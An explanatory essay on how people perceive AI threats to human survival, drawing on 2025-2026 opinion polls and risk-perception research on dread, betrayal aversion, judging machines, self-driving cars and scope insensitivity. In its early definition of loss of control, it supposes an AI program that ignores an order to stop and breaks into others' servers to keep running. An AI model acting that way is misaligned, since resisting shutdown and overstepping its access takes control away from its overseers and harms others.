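# How people judge AI threats to human survival: intuitions about death, extinction and human nature

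## What people accept and what they dismiss

Artificial intelligence can endanger people if someone uses it to hurt others, or if an AI system acts on its own against the wishes of the people who run it. In 2026 leading figures in the industry warned publicly that the technology might eventually kill everyone, and pollsters asked the public about those warnings. The answers show risk perception, meaning how dangerous something seems to people, as distinct from a measured or modelled probability of harm. Whether the warnings are right depends on the machines and the institutions that build them, but people also judge them using ideas about death, war, greed and human worth that are much older than computers.

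In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in September, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 73% of American adults were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%) that "future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival", while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. But when asked which of two things concerned them more, 52% chose "AI being used by humans to do harm to humanity" and only 33% chose "autonomous AI agents doing harm to humanity". Another 2% volunteered that there would be no harm, and 12% gave no opinion. The pollsters reached 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 points, as Al-Ahed News reported in *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*.

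Misuse is harm done by people who use AI as a tool, as when a swindler clones a young woman's voice and phones her parents for money. Loss of control is harm done by AI systems acting against the wishes of the people responsible for them. A program that ignores a company's order to stop and breaks into someone else's servers to keep running would be an example. Extinction is the death of all humans. An existential risk is a risk of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would count as such a loss, even with billions of people alive under it.

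Misuse and loss of control could each lead to extinction or to something far smaller. A sect could end the human race by releasing a deadly virus it had designed with AI, whereas loss of control could mean only that an AI agent wiped a shop's customer records. The answers to Quinnipiac's two questions do not contradict each other, because the first question was about survival and the second was about "harm to humanity", which covers anything from mass fraud to the death of everyone. Since 73% and 52% add up to 125%, at least a quarter of the sample both worried that AI systems could threaten human survival and worried more about the people who use them.

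### Belief, tolerance and rank

To "accept" a risk can mean believing that it is real, as when a smoker accepts that cigarettes cause cancer, or tolerating it, as when a smoker is willing to run that risk. People also differ in how high they rank the danger among all the other problems that need money and attention.

One person can give quite different answers about how likely extinction from AI is, whether the risk is tolerable, and how it ranks against other issues. A nurse might think extinction from AI fairly likely this century and want companies to halt until somebody can show that their systems are safe, yet still base her vote on hospital waiting lists. Her brother might put the chance at one in a hundred and want the work to continue because he has an illness that AI might help cure. He, too, might rank other issues above the risk from AI.

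In American polls from October 2025 to October 2026, the share of people who expressed concern or belief that AI threatens human survival ranged from 27% to 73%, and much of the variation follows the wording. The highest figure, Quinnipiac's 73%, is for the mildest claim, concern about something that "could potentially" happen. In a Public First poll for *Politico*, conducted online with 2,064 adults from 13 to 15 September 2026, 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, 63% in all, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). In an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 adults for Yahoo News, 53% called the destruction of humanity by AI somewhat or very likely, according to the SmarterArticles blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). An October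 2026 poll by ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos included a stronger answer, a "high risk" of human extinction, which 33% chose, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The lowest figure, 27%, is the share of 3,008 registered voters who said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, in The Argument magazine's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026).

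These polls sampled different groups at different times, and The Argument's was taken in late May and early June, before the warnings of September. Still, fairly similar shares gave the strongest answers. The "almost certain" and "significant" groups in the *Politico* poll total 37%, near the 33% who saw a high risk in October. Perhaps a third of American adults think the danger is grave. Another third or so agree with a softer statement, and what they believe is harder to tell. Concern depends on both how likely something is and how bad it would be, so a person who put the chance of extinction at one in a hundred could truthfully say she was very concerned. "Destroy humanity" is also ambiguous, and some respondents probably took it to mean a collapse of civilisation that some people survive.

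How much AI risk people tolerate depends on what else they think they would have to give up. In the *Politico* poll, 48% said AI was already "good enough" and wanted a pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted development to continue for its benefits. The first option combines two opinions, since someone might want a pause without thinking today's AI is good enough. Even so, the totals mean that at least 15% of the sample saw a moderate risk or worse and did not choose the pause. Quinnipiac offered four options on the pace of development, and 30% chose to stop work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% chose to slow down. Very few people wanted a complete stop in CBS News's *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), for which YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September. Most thought that the US had to develop AI faster than China and that AI could bring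 medical and scientific breakthroughs, so they wanted development to slow down rather than stop. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, published in October, 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times in *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

People's use of AI doesn't show that they tolerate the risk or disbelieve in it. SmarterArticles emphasizes that 85% of chatbot users in the Yahoo survey found chatbots at least somewhat helpful, even though a majority of the same sample thought AI was likely to destroy humanity. Use and worry also went together in a 2023 YouGov survey, in which 63% of Americans who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. One person giving up chatbots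 doesn't change the risk, and someone who understands this may keep using them without being inconsistent.

People also differ over who should take such a risk on their behalf. In the Quinnipiac poll, 45% had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% had not so much, 21% had some and 3% had a lot. In the same poll, 86% would require the companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. CBS News likewise found that people tend not to expect the companies to manage AI responsibly on their own. Distrust can be a reason to believe in the danger as well as a reason to dismiss it, and low trust does not mean that people think the warnings are a trick. About half of the *Politico* sample said that industry leaders who speak of AI killing humanity believe it, while 26% thought such talk was marketing.

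Few voters rank AI among their most important issues, even when they think it is likely to cause extinction. In The Argument's poll, which asked the same voters about both, only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Another 25% thought extinction from AI likely but did not name AI. Only about 2% did both, so most of the voters who named AI must have had another concern in mind, perhaps jobs. The headline's "don't care" goes too far, since voters who can name only two issues may care about others. The AP-NORC poll let people rate as many things important as they liked, and about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting the workforce. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota who spoke to the Associated Press about the poll, said his first concern was the loss of jobs, including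 his own. He also brought up *The Terminator* and said there was nothing he could do to control AI's course. Psychologists have run experiments on a separate question, whether people think preventing extinction should be society's highest priority.

### The political shift

American liberals have become more worried that AI will end humanity, while conservatives' concern has barely changed. In April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% chose one of the two most concerned answers (YouGov, 2023). YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the shares for that year were 42% among liberals and 45% among conservatives. By September 2026, they were 61% and 44%.

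Independent polling by Pew Research Center shows a similar shift on the left. *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) reports that the share of liberal Democrats who feel more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life rose from 45% in 2023 to 63% in June 2026. Among conservative Republicans the share fell by 14 points, whereas YouGov's figure for conservatives stayed flat. The pollsters asked different questions, and some conservatives may have warmed to AI at work and at home without changing their minds about extinction.

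The gap between the parties seems to widen when the risk in question is more severe. In the *Politico* poll, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, as did 60% of Donald Trump's voters, although Trump has called the warnings a "hoax". In the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) includes a poll run with *The Economist* in which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. CBS News, however, found that views in its own data did not closely follow party or age, and that people who expected AI to take jobs were also gloomier about it in other respects. Party therefore explains part of the pattern at most. The partisan gap is still a reason to treat any single national figure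 with care, because people's answers about extinction may now partly reflect their politics as well as their views of AI.

### What people say without a prompt

All these pollsters mentioned the idea of a deadly AI in their questions. In the summer of 2024, Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, a survey for the research group Rethink Priorities, asked 1,452 British adults to write down three things "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity in the next 100 years", without mentioning AI. They sorted the replies into categories with a language model, checked the sorting by hand and weighted the results to match the adult population. Climate change appeared in 58% of the lists, nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction in 42%, pandemics in 37%, and asteroids and other cosmic events in 25%. AI appeared in 9%, about the same as natural disasters.

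The year before, YouGov had shown Britons a list of threats and let them pick up to three; about 17% picked AI. Most of YouGov's respondents seem to have picked only two, Elsey and Moss note, whereas nearly all of theirs gave three. That difference should have lowered YouGov's percentages, as it apparently did for climate change, which 38% picked. But AI scored higher on YouGov's list than when people had to name threats themselves. Elsey and Moss offer two speculative explanations. People may not think of AI by themselves but find the idea plausible once they see it, or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly.

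Naming AI may increase concern even when the survey question already raises the threat of extinction. In 2026 YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were that "a technology" would end the human race, and 41% were very or somewhat concerned. The AI version of the question drew 46% in 2023, although anyone who fears that AI will end the human race should also fear that a technology will. But the gap is small, and the surveys were three years apart.

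The British figure of 9% comes from a survey of one country two years before the warnings of September 2026, and a repeat today might give a very different result. It is still a reason to be cautious about the high percentages, which must partly come from people who had thought little about the matter until a pollster raised it.

### The limits of a forced choice

Quinnipiac found that 52% of Americans were more concerned about misuse of AI and 33% about loss of control. Because the poll made people choose between the two fears, it didn't measure how strong either was, so it can't show whether Americans take misuse seriously or dismiss loss of control. Suppose one person puts the chance of a catastrophe from runaway AI at 30% and from people armed with AI at 40%, while another puts them at one in a million and one in a thousand. Both would say that misuse concerns them more, even though the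 first is terrified of both dangers and the second is barely troubled by either.

Asking about each fear separately avoids this problem. CBS News reported that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and even more worry that people will use them to harm others. Quinnipiac found the same order, but in the CBS poll a majority holds even the less common fear. The ABC poll also asked about risks one at a time. Besides the 33% for extinction, the shares who saw a high risk were 73% for AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% for the loss of many jobs and 62% for people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI. The poll doesn't show how much of the 73% is fear of loss of control, since "AI hacking" could mean either a person using AI to break in or an AI breaking in unprompted.

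These percentages don't explain why people give more weight to harm by a person than to the same harm by a machine, or why those who expect extinction rank it below wages or hospitals. They also don't show how much worse people think it would be for everyone to die than for very many to die. Some people would accept the risk because everyone alive will die anyway. Others see no reason a machine would want to hurt anyone, or are reassured that humanity has survived its past wars. Some believe the danger is real because companies are greedy, while others think the same greed makes the warnings a sales pitch. A few doubt that humanity deserves to survive.

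## How the source of a danger changes the judgement

If a hundred people die skiing this winter and a hundred die in a leak from a chemical plant, the leak will cause far more alarm. The skiers chose to ski, whereas the plant's neighbours had no say in the leak and could do little to protect themselves. Researchers have measured such differences since the 1960s, when many engineers thought fears of nuclear power were out of proportion. People bring the same habits of judgement to AI, but apply them differently to a machine than to a person using one.

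### Chosen and imposed risks

The best-known early estimate is from the engineer Chauncey Starr's *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969). He assumed that trial and error had already led society to an acceptable balance between a technology's benefits and the deaths it causes, so he could infer that balance from past statistics. For each activity, he estimated the chance of death per hour of exposure and compared it with the yearly benefit in dollars per person. For similar benefits, people seemed to accept voluntary risks, such as hunting or smoking, about a thousand times greater than involuntary ones, such as the electricity supply. At that ratio, people who accept a sport that kills one participant in 10,000 each year would want an equally beneficial power plant to kill no more than one neighbour in ten million.

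The thousandfold figure depends on the assumption that people find acceptable whatever risks they put up with. Many smokers in 1950 did not know the odds, and a family living beside a factory may have had no money to move. Starr recognised that authorities or dogma can influence what the public accepts. The activities he compared also differed in ways other than voluntariness. For example, a skier can slow down, and a skiing accident rarely kills many people at once. Researchers had to ask people about each of these qualities to separate their effects.

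### Dread and unfamiliarity

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues gave members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, and their husbands, a list of 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles and food colouring to handguns and nuclear power. Some participants judged how much each item benefited society, and others judged the risk of dying from it. Both groups gave the lowest item a 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so an item judged twice as risky as the safest got a 20. Everyone then said how much safer each item would have to be to become acceptable, or how much riskier it could get and still be acceptable.

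Finally, they rated all 30 items on nine seven-point scales. Six covered whether people take on the risk voluntarily, whether it kills at once or later, how well the people exposed to it understand it, how well scientists understand it, how far skill or care can prevent harm, and how new it is. The other three covered whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, whether people can think about it calmly or dread it, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

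The answers overlapped a good deal, so that items that seemed new, for instance, also tended to seem poorly understood. The researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying dimensions that can account for most of the overlap between many scales, and found that two were enough. The first, unfamiliarity, combined newness, poor knowledge and delayed effects. The second, dread, is the feeling evoked by dangers that seem uncontrollable, fatal and catastrophic, although in the 1978 data it consisted mainly of how likely people were to die. The broader version of dread came from later work, including Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987), which mapped 81 hazards using 18 scales. The more dread a hazard evoked, the riskier people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Experts' judgements followed yearly deaths more closely.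 League members ranked nuclear power the riskiest of the 30 original items, and experts ranked it twentieth.

The pattern held when Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable*, repeated the original study online with 75 Americans. The participants' ranking of the 30 risks correlated at 0.83 with the 1978 ranking.

| Average rating in Fox-Glassman and Weber | Nuclear power | Motor vehicles | Smoking |
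|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary (1 to 7) | 5.08 | 3.04 | 1.66 |
| Controllable by the person exposed (1 to 7) | 2.19 | 4.41 | 5.03 |
| Kills many at once (1 to 7) | 5.97 | 4.10 | 2.36 |
| Dread (1 to 7) | 5.28 | 2.56 | 2.69 |
| Perceived risk (safest item = 10) | 64 | 50 | 56 |

Smoking comes close to nuclear power on perceived risk, even though people choose it, can control it and feel little dread of it. They evidently know that it kills. Voluntariness, which Starr emphasised, had almost no correlation with perceived risk in the 1978 data (0.08). But in the repeat study, each step towards "involuntary" on the seven-point scale went with about 10 more points of perceived risk. That estimate is rough because it comes from separating nine overlapping scales with data on only 30 items.

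In the repeat study, dread and unfamiliarity together accounted for 60% of the variation in perceived risk. Perceived risk rose with dread but fell with unfamiliarity. People gave their highest ratings to dangers they know well, such as handguns, smoking and police work. So the strangeness of AI is probably not enough to explain why people fear it.

The study also shows that people can rate a risk as high and still accept it. Fox-Glassman and Weber found that handguns had the highest perceived risk, at 77, yet participants on average considered that level about acceptable. In 1978, people wanted larger reductions in the risks they thought were greater, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.75 in the two groups. In the repeat study, the correlations fell to 0.19 and 0.25, too low to distinguish from chance in a list of 30.

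In *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) collected ratings of 1,004 sources of risk, including AI, on the same nine scales. The scales predicted about 82% of the variation in perceived risk. A single dimension close to dread accounted for most of the pattern. Unfamiliarity, which had looked like a separate dimension in the short list of 1978, was no longer clearly distinct from it.

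If dread matters most, a person's judgement of AI should depend heavily on what kind of AI she imagines. A program that drafts letters is a tool she chose and can switch off. Extinction caused by AI would be involuntary, uncontrollable, fatal and catastrophic, so it would score near the extreme on almost every scale that makes up dread. Two people can therefore rate "AI" very differently without disagreeing about any particular danger.

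The perceived benefits of a technology can also affect how people judge its dangers. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public Challenge Socially Accepted AI* (2024) applied the rating method to AI and found that, in judging its overall value, the public gave risks about half as much weight as benefits, while academic experts gave them about a third as much. It also notes that earlier research on other technologies consistently found that people who think a technology useful tend to think it safer. Fox-Glassman and Weber found no such link across their 30 items, perhaps because different participants rated the benefits and the risks. The link may well arise when one person's general liking for a technology influences both ratings. Someone who enjoys using a chatbot might then think AI less likely to cause a disaster, although the chatbot's usefulness for writing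 emails is no evidence about that.

### Betrayal by a protector

Koehler and Gershoff (2003), in *Betrayal Aversion*, tested how people react when a safety device causes the kind of harm it is meant to prevent. They asked people to choose between two cars at the same price. With one car's airbag, 2% of drivers in serious accidents would die from the impact. With the other, 1% would die from the impact and the force of the airbag inflating would kill a further 0.01%. Over two-thirds chose the first car.

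In 10,000 serious accidents, 200 drivers would die in the first car and 101 in the second. Most participants chose the first car, accepting 99 more deaths overall to avoid the one that the second car's airbag would cause. When the researchers offered risks of 2% and 1.01% without any betrayal, people chose the smaller risk, so they had not misread the numbers. The researchers found similar results with vaccines and smoke alarms.

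AI systems that companies sell as helpers are an obvious case for betrayal aversion. People would probably be more shocked if a hospital program gave a patient a lethal dose than if it failed to spot a fatal disease. Loss of control could be a betrayal on the largest scale, since systems that people built to serve them would kill them. But a person has to trust something before it can betray her, so someone who never expected an AI system to protect her may not see its failure as a betrayal.

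### Nature, people and machines

People also judge the same bad outcome more harshly when humans rather than nature caused it, as Siegrist and Sütterlin (2014) found in four experiments for *Human and Nature-Caused Hazards*. The same number of dead birds, for example, seemed worse after an oil spill than after a natural event. Participants also judged nuclear power more negatively than solar power, even when they received identical risk information about both. The feelings that each cause aroused accounted for the difference.

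On this evidence, a disaster from AI should seem worse than an asteroid strike with the same death toll, because engineers make AI. An AI system that acted against its makers' wishes would be harder to classify, because people built it, as they built the oil tanker, but nobody would have wanted the result.

For *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), Hidalgo and colleagues wrote more than 80 scenarios in which something goes wrong or someone makes a hard choice, each in two versions that differed only in whether a human or a machine acted. Each participant saw one version, so nobody could try to judge the two consistently. In one scenario, a tsunami is about to hit a town of 10,000. A politician or an algorithm can either save half the inhabitants for certain or try to evacuate everyone, with a 50% chance of success. When the attempt to save everyone failed and many people died, participants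 judged the politician's decision much more favourably than the algorithm's.

Participants seemed to give the politician credit for meaning well. From the full set of scenarios, Hidalgo and colleagues concluded that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. People are therefore more forgiving of an accident when a human causes it than when a machine does. They also judge a cruel human more harshly than an equally harmful machine, because only the human has a bad intention to condemn.

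### How safe a machine must be

Self-driving cars are the most common case in which people must decide how much harm from a machine to tolerate. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people in China. They asked some whether various levels of traffic risk were acceptable for self-driving cars, and asked others about the same levels for cars with human drivers. By comparing the levels that equal shares of each group accepted, they calculated that self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human drivers for people to tolerate them. Half the respondents hoped for a stricter standard, with about a hundredth of the risk of current traffic.

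Suppose that human drivers in some country kill 40,000 people a year, and that machines would kill 32,000 if they did all the driving. Switching would save 8,000 lives a year. A public that wanted machines to be four to five times as safe as human drivers would refuse to switch until the machines' yearly toll fell to between 8,000 and 10,000. The stricter standard would require a toll of about 400. If the machines never improved, keeping human drivers for ten years would lead to 80,000 more deaths than switching. If the machines' toll instead fell steadily from 32,000 to 10,000 over the decade, whether or not they were in use, they would have killed an average of 21,000 people a year, so waiting would lead to about 190,000 more deaths.

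Betrayal aversion is one reason to reject the machines. Some of the 32,000 people killed would have survived with human drivers. The machines might prevent 20,000 deaths, because they never drink or fall asleep, but cause 12,000 others through mistakes that no human driver would make, such as failing to recognise a child in a carnival costume. Newspapers could name the 12,000, but nobody would ever know which 20,000 people had been saved. Blame is another reason. A jury might forgive a father who skidded on ice while rushing his daughter to hospital because he meant well, but it could not excuse a car's software on those grounds.

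Control is another reason, and sometimes a good one. A sober, careful driver might have half the average risk of dying on the road. Machines that cut the average by a fifth and spread the remaining risk evenly would raise hers by 60%, so she would have a sound selfish reason to refuse them. But too many people believe they are that driver. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) found that this overconfidence helps explain why people want self-driving cars to be so much safer than the average human driver. Dread is a further reason, because a faulty software update could make thousands of cars fail at once. However, if the estimate of 32,000 deaths already allows for such failures, they are no reason to expect more.

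The size of the double standard is uncertain. In Fox-Glassman and Weber's study, participants said that ordinary motor vehicles should be about five to eight times safer than they were, depending on whether they had rated benefits or risks beforehand. The question was hard and the groups were small, but the answers suggest that people don't think human driving is safe enough either. They tolerate it because they are used to it and because giving it up would be hard. A new technology needs approval for risks of a kind that an old one has imposed for a century. Liu and colleagues did find a gap when they asked the same questions about self-driving and human-driven cars, but familiarity with human-driven cars could partly explain it.

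### Why people may still fear the misuser more

In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% of respondents feared people armed with AI more than autonomous AI, while 33% feared autonomous AI more. One might have expected the reverse if people hold machines to a higher standard than drivers.

The two findings may answer different questions. In a survey on self-driving cars, respondents are told the risk and say whether they would tolerate it. When a poll is about which danger concerns them more, they have to estimate the probabilities themselves. A woman might refuse to ride in a car that is only a fifth safer than the average driver and still think that a fraudster with a voice-cloning program is far likelier to harm her than an AI acting alone. Fox-Glassman and Weber's ratings of handguns show the same difference between how risky people believe something is and how much risk they will tolerate from it.

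Misuse is also easier to picture, because much of it has already happened. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* (2025) describes research in which people clearly distinguished tangible problems from abstract scenarios, and were generally more worried by immediate risks of AI than by a future in which it threatens humanity. That comparison concerns when the harm would come rather than who would cause it, but the two overlap, because fraud and faked videos are current problems while machines that rebel are found mostly in films.

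Researchers could test whether people worry more about misuse only because they think it more probable. They could tell people that a hundred deaths from misuse and a hundred from an AI acting against its operators' wishes were equally likely, then ask which they would pay more to prevent. If probability explains the greater worry, the preference for preventing misuse should disappear, and it might even reverse. Neither the polls nor the self-driving surveys included this comparison.

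Another explanation is that people look for a mind behind harm. They can easily see why a burglar or a terrorist is dangerous, because each has a clear motive. A machine that seems to want nothing looks more like a kettle, which can burn someone but not on purpose. This explanation assumes only that many people think an AI system could not acquire harmful aims, whether or not it could.

Psychologists often divide what people see in a mind into the capacity to plan and act, and the capacity to feel. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) tested both in four experiments with 2,702 American adults. Participants read about Corion, an imaginary assistant that did calculations and looked up information. An autonomous Corion could turn itself on and choose its own goals, and one day it dropped its calculations to read about wind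 and heat. A sentient Corion had senses and moods and felt intense pleasure at a cool breeze. Contrasting versions lacked these abilities. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed that AI might be harmful, for example to future generations.

Autonomy raised the perceived threat in every experiment that varied it, by about half a point in the first, which had 254 participants. Sentience raised it by a similar amount in the second experiment, with 256 people, but had no effect in the third and fourth, which were much larger. Readers in the second experiment had to guess whether Corion was autonomous, and those who read that it had feelings rated its autonomy about 37 points higher on a 100-point scale than those who read that it had none. In the later experiments, readers knew whether it was autonomous. Pauketat and colleagues therefore suspect that sentience had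 seemed threatening because it implied autonomy.

These results support part of the explanation. People find a machine that sets its own goals more threatening than one that does not, even when its chosen goal is to read about the weather and they hear of no hostile intention. The results also suggest how doubts about machine feelings could reassure someone indirectly, if she assumes that a thing without feelings cannot act for itself. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that runs psychological studies, compared 16 worries about AI and found that the suffering of AI systems came clearly last. It suggests that many people find AI consciousness implausible or do not think that AI deserves moral concern. But people who worry little about an AI's suffering may still think it can pursue goals, and a system would not need feelings to do so.

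The effects are too small to explain the poll by themselves. In the fourth and largest experiment, autonomy accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in perceived threat, and it did not increase support for banning advanced AI in any of the three experiments that varied it. None of the four experiments compared Corion with a human criminal. Quinnipiac's question already described the AI agents as "autonomous", so the explanation works only if many respondents did not take the word to mean that the agents had their own goals. That is possible, since a robot vacuum cleaner is autonomous in the sense that nobody steers it, yet hardly anyone thinks it has goals.

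The importance of intentions can also explain why people judge machines harshly yet fear other people more. After a crash, people judge the outcome, and a machine has no good intention to excuse it. Before any harm has happened, people have to guess where it will come from, and they naturally suspect whoever has a reason to cause it. Someone who believes that machines do not mean anything by what they do would therefore judge a machine severely for a crash but worry little about machines rebelling. This explanation fits the results of Hidalgo and colleagues as well as those on autonomy, but an experiment would have to ask the same people both kinds of question to confirm it.

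### Whether dread is a mistake

The case against letting dread guide policy is that more people die as a result. In *Risk within Reason*, Zeckhauser and Viscusi (1990) call the way society manages risks to life deeply flawed. They argue that society gives too much weight to improbable but vivid dangers, such as terrorism or traces of carcinogens, and to new technologies whose risks are hard to estimate. It also worries more about harm from acting than from failing to act, and does too little about the risks from cars and diet. If a government spends a million dollars preventing one death when the same money could have prevented ten, nine more people die.

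Linnerooth-Bayer (1993), in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, questioned this diagnosis. She accepted that most early deaths do not occur in collective disasters, but asked whether an aversion to disasters is irrational once fairness is considered. A smoker takes the risk and gets the pleasure, whereas when a chemical plant leaks, the neighbours take the risk and the owners get most of the profit. People who object more to the leak need not have miscounted the deaths. They may think that nobody should gain by endangering others who never agreed to it. Many who object to the development of AI make the same complaint about the companies developing it.

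Surveys can check whether people do miscount. Friedman (2019), in *Priorities for Preventive Action*, notes that people trying to raise awareness of dangers, including AI, assume that voters would give these dangers higher priority if they understood the potential damage. He asked 3,000 Americans to compare 100 life-threatening risks two at a time. Their ranking of how many people each risk kills correlated at 0.82 with the real figures, so they were fairly well informed. But this knowledge explained little of what they wanted the government to do. Their views on which victims deserved protection and where the government should intervene explained much more.

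Friedman's results make it hard to attribute all such priorities to ignorance. They do not show that the priorities are right, since a person can know the death tolls and still hold an unfair view of who deserves help. The risks he studied had records of deaths, but extinction from AI has none, so errors about the size of the risk could matter far more in that case.

The airbag experiment is a useful test of the defence based on consent and fairness. The same driver faces both risks, chooses freely between them and pays the same price, so neither consent nor fairness is a reason to prefer the more dangerous car. The only remaining reason is a special horror of being killed by a device meant to protect her. A driver may act on that horror at her own risk, but it is much harder to defend a safety regulator who makes the same choice for 10,000 crash victims, because 99 more of them will die.

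Fairness matters more in the driving example, because some of the 12,000 people whom the machines would kill would have survived among human drivers, and they might fairly ask why they should die for a better average. But the 20,000 whom the machines would save have the same complaint about human drivers, since they never consented to share the road with drunks. A defender of the higher standard has to explain why the claims of the 12,000 should outweigh those of the 20,000, and being used to drunk drivers is a poor reason. She could reply that the machines' makers should first have to show who would bear the new risks and compensate the victims' families. That would be a condition for switching to machines, but it would not justify waiting until the toll fell to 8,000.

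Control can matter even to someone who cares only about the number of deaths, because people can usually correct a danger they control, whereas one they cannot control may grow. Considering control doesn't improve a good estimate of car deaths, because the yearly toll already reflects how often drivers and engineers prevent crashes. Nobody has comparable statistics for AI that acts against its operators' wishes, so the lack of control that people dread would be relevant evidence of how bad such an event could get and whether anyone could stop it. It would be much weaker evidence of how likely the event is to begin. A lack of dread is not evidence of safety either, if it comes from assuming that a machine without feelings cannot have goals.

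## Many deaths and the death of everyone

The Americans in Friedman's survey knew roughly which risks kill the most people. But a person can know that one disaster killed ten times as many people as another without caring ten times as much. This tendency for concern to grow far less than the number of victims is called scope insensitivity. If it holds for the largest numbers, eight billion deaths may feel little worse than eighty million. Extinction would also mean that there were no future generations, and philosophers disagree about whether that would be a further loss.

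### How concern grows with the death toll

In the summer of 1994, more than a million Rwandans fled to Zaire, where cholera spread through the camps. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996) asked 54 students to imagine that they were officials of a small country choosing which programmes to fund. Two of the programmes would each supply enough clean water to save 4,500 refugees, one in a camp of 11,000 and the other in a camp of 250,000. The students compared each of these with a roads programme and a jobs programme, on a scale that ran to six points in either direction. On average, they favoured the refugees by 0.45 points when the camp was small, but favoured roads or jobs by 0.20 points when it was large. This difference was modest, but at the end 44% said it was better to save lives in the smaller camp, although nearly all of them had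 just agreed that both programmes would save the same number.

In a second experiment, 162 students decided whether to send a plane that could purify enough water to keep about 1,500 people alive each day. They sent it 93% of the time when the camp was small and 59% of the time when it was large. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues call this effect psychophysical numbing. They compare it to the way people see light, because one more candle makes an obvious difference in a dark room but hardly any in a bright one. Writers often call the same effect "psychic numbing", a term the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton originally used for what happened to survivors of Hiroshima, who saw so much horror that they soon stopped feeling it.

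Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues describe a related experiment that measured the effect. People's sense of the size of a war's death toll grew in proportion to the number of deaths raised to the power of 0.32, so a toll had to be nearly nine times as large to seem twice as large. When the researchers expressed the same totals as deaths per day, the exponent rose to 0.99, meaning that people's judgements were almost directly proportional to the number of deaths.

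The effect has replicated only in part. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated both refugee experiments with 4,799 people in the US and Britain. The plane experiment reproduced the effect both times. The experiment with roads and jobs failed to reproduce it three times, and participants in those attempts preferred to save the smaller proportion of refugees. Ziano and colleagues suggest that the result may depend on how people make the comparison and whether they put their own country first.

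Studies of money give similarly mixed results. In one study of donations, people offered about as much for one child as for twenty, but when Data Colada, a blog about research methods, repeated it, people gave more for twenty. *Investigating (sequential) unit asking* describes a failed attempt to make donations rise in proportion to need by first asking people what they would give to one person. Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, asked people what they would pay to prevent oil spills of four sizes in Arctic Norway, but their main analysis was ambiguous about whether people would pay more to prevent larger spills. In Chung (2025), *Can Virtual Reality Enhance Scope Sensitivity?*, people who watched a high-quality video about the Amazon offered more to protect a larger area of forest. People can evidently respond to scale when it is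 easy to picture or compare.

These findings are hard to extend to extinction, since no experiment can show anyone eight billion deaths. If the exponent of 0.32 held at that scale, the death of everyone would seem only about four times as bad as a disaster that killed one person in a hundred. But the students who favoured the small camp were drawn to saving a large share of the people in danger, and preventing extinction would save all of them. So even if numbing makes people care too little about the number of deaths, it may not make them care too little about preventing extinction.

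### Parfit's comparison

Even someone who fully grasped how bad each death is might not see why extinction is different. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. He assumed that peace is best and the death of everyone worst, and asked whether the difference is greater between peace and the war that kills 99%, or between the two wars. He expected most people to choose the first difference, but he thought the second was much greater.

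In a world of eight billion people, killing 99% would cause 7.92 billion deaths, and killing everyone would add another 80 million. The first loss is 99 times as large by number of deaths, but Parfit thought the second was greater because survivors could rebuild, and their descendants might continue for a very long time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimates that at least 10 million billion people could still live if humanity survives, a figure he considers conservative. If each of those lives counts as much as a life today, losing them would be more than a million times worse than losing 7.92 billion people.

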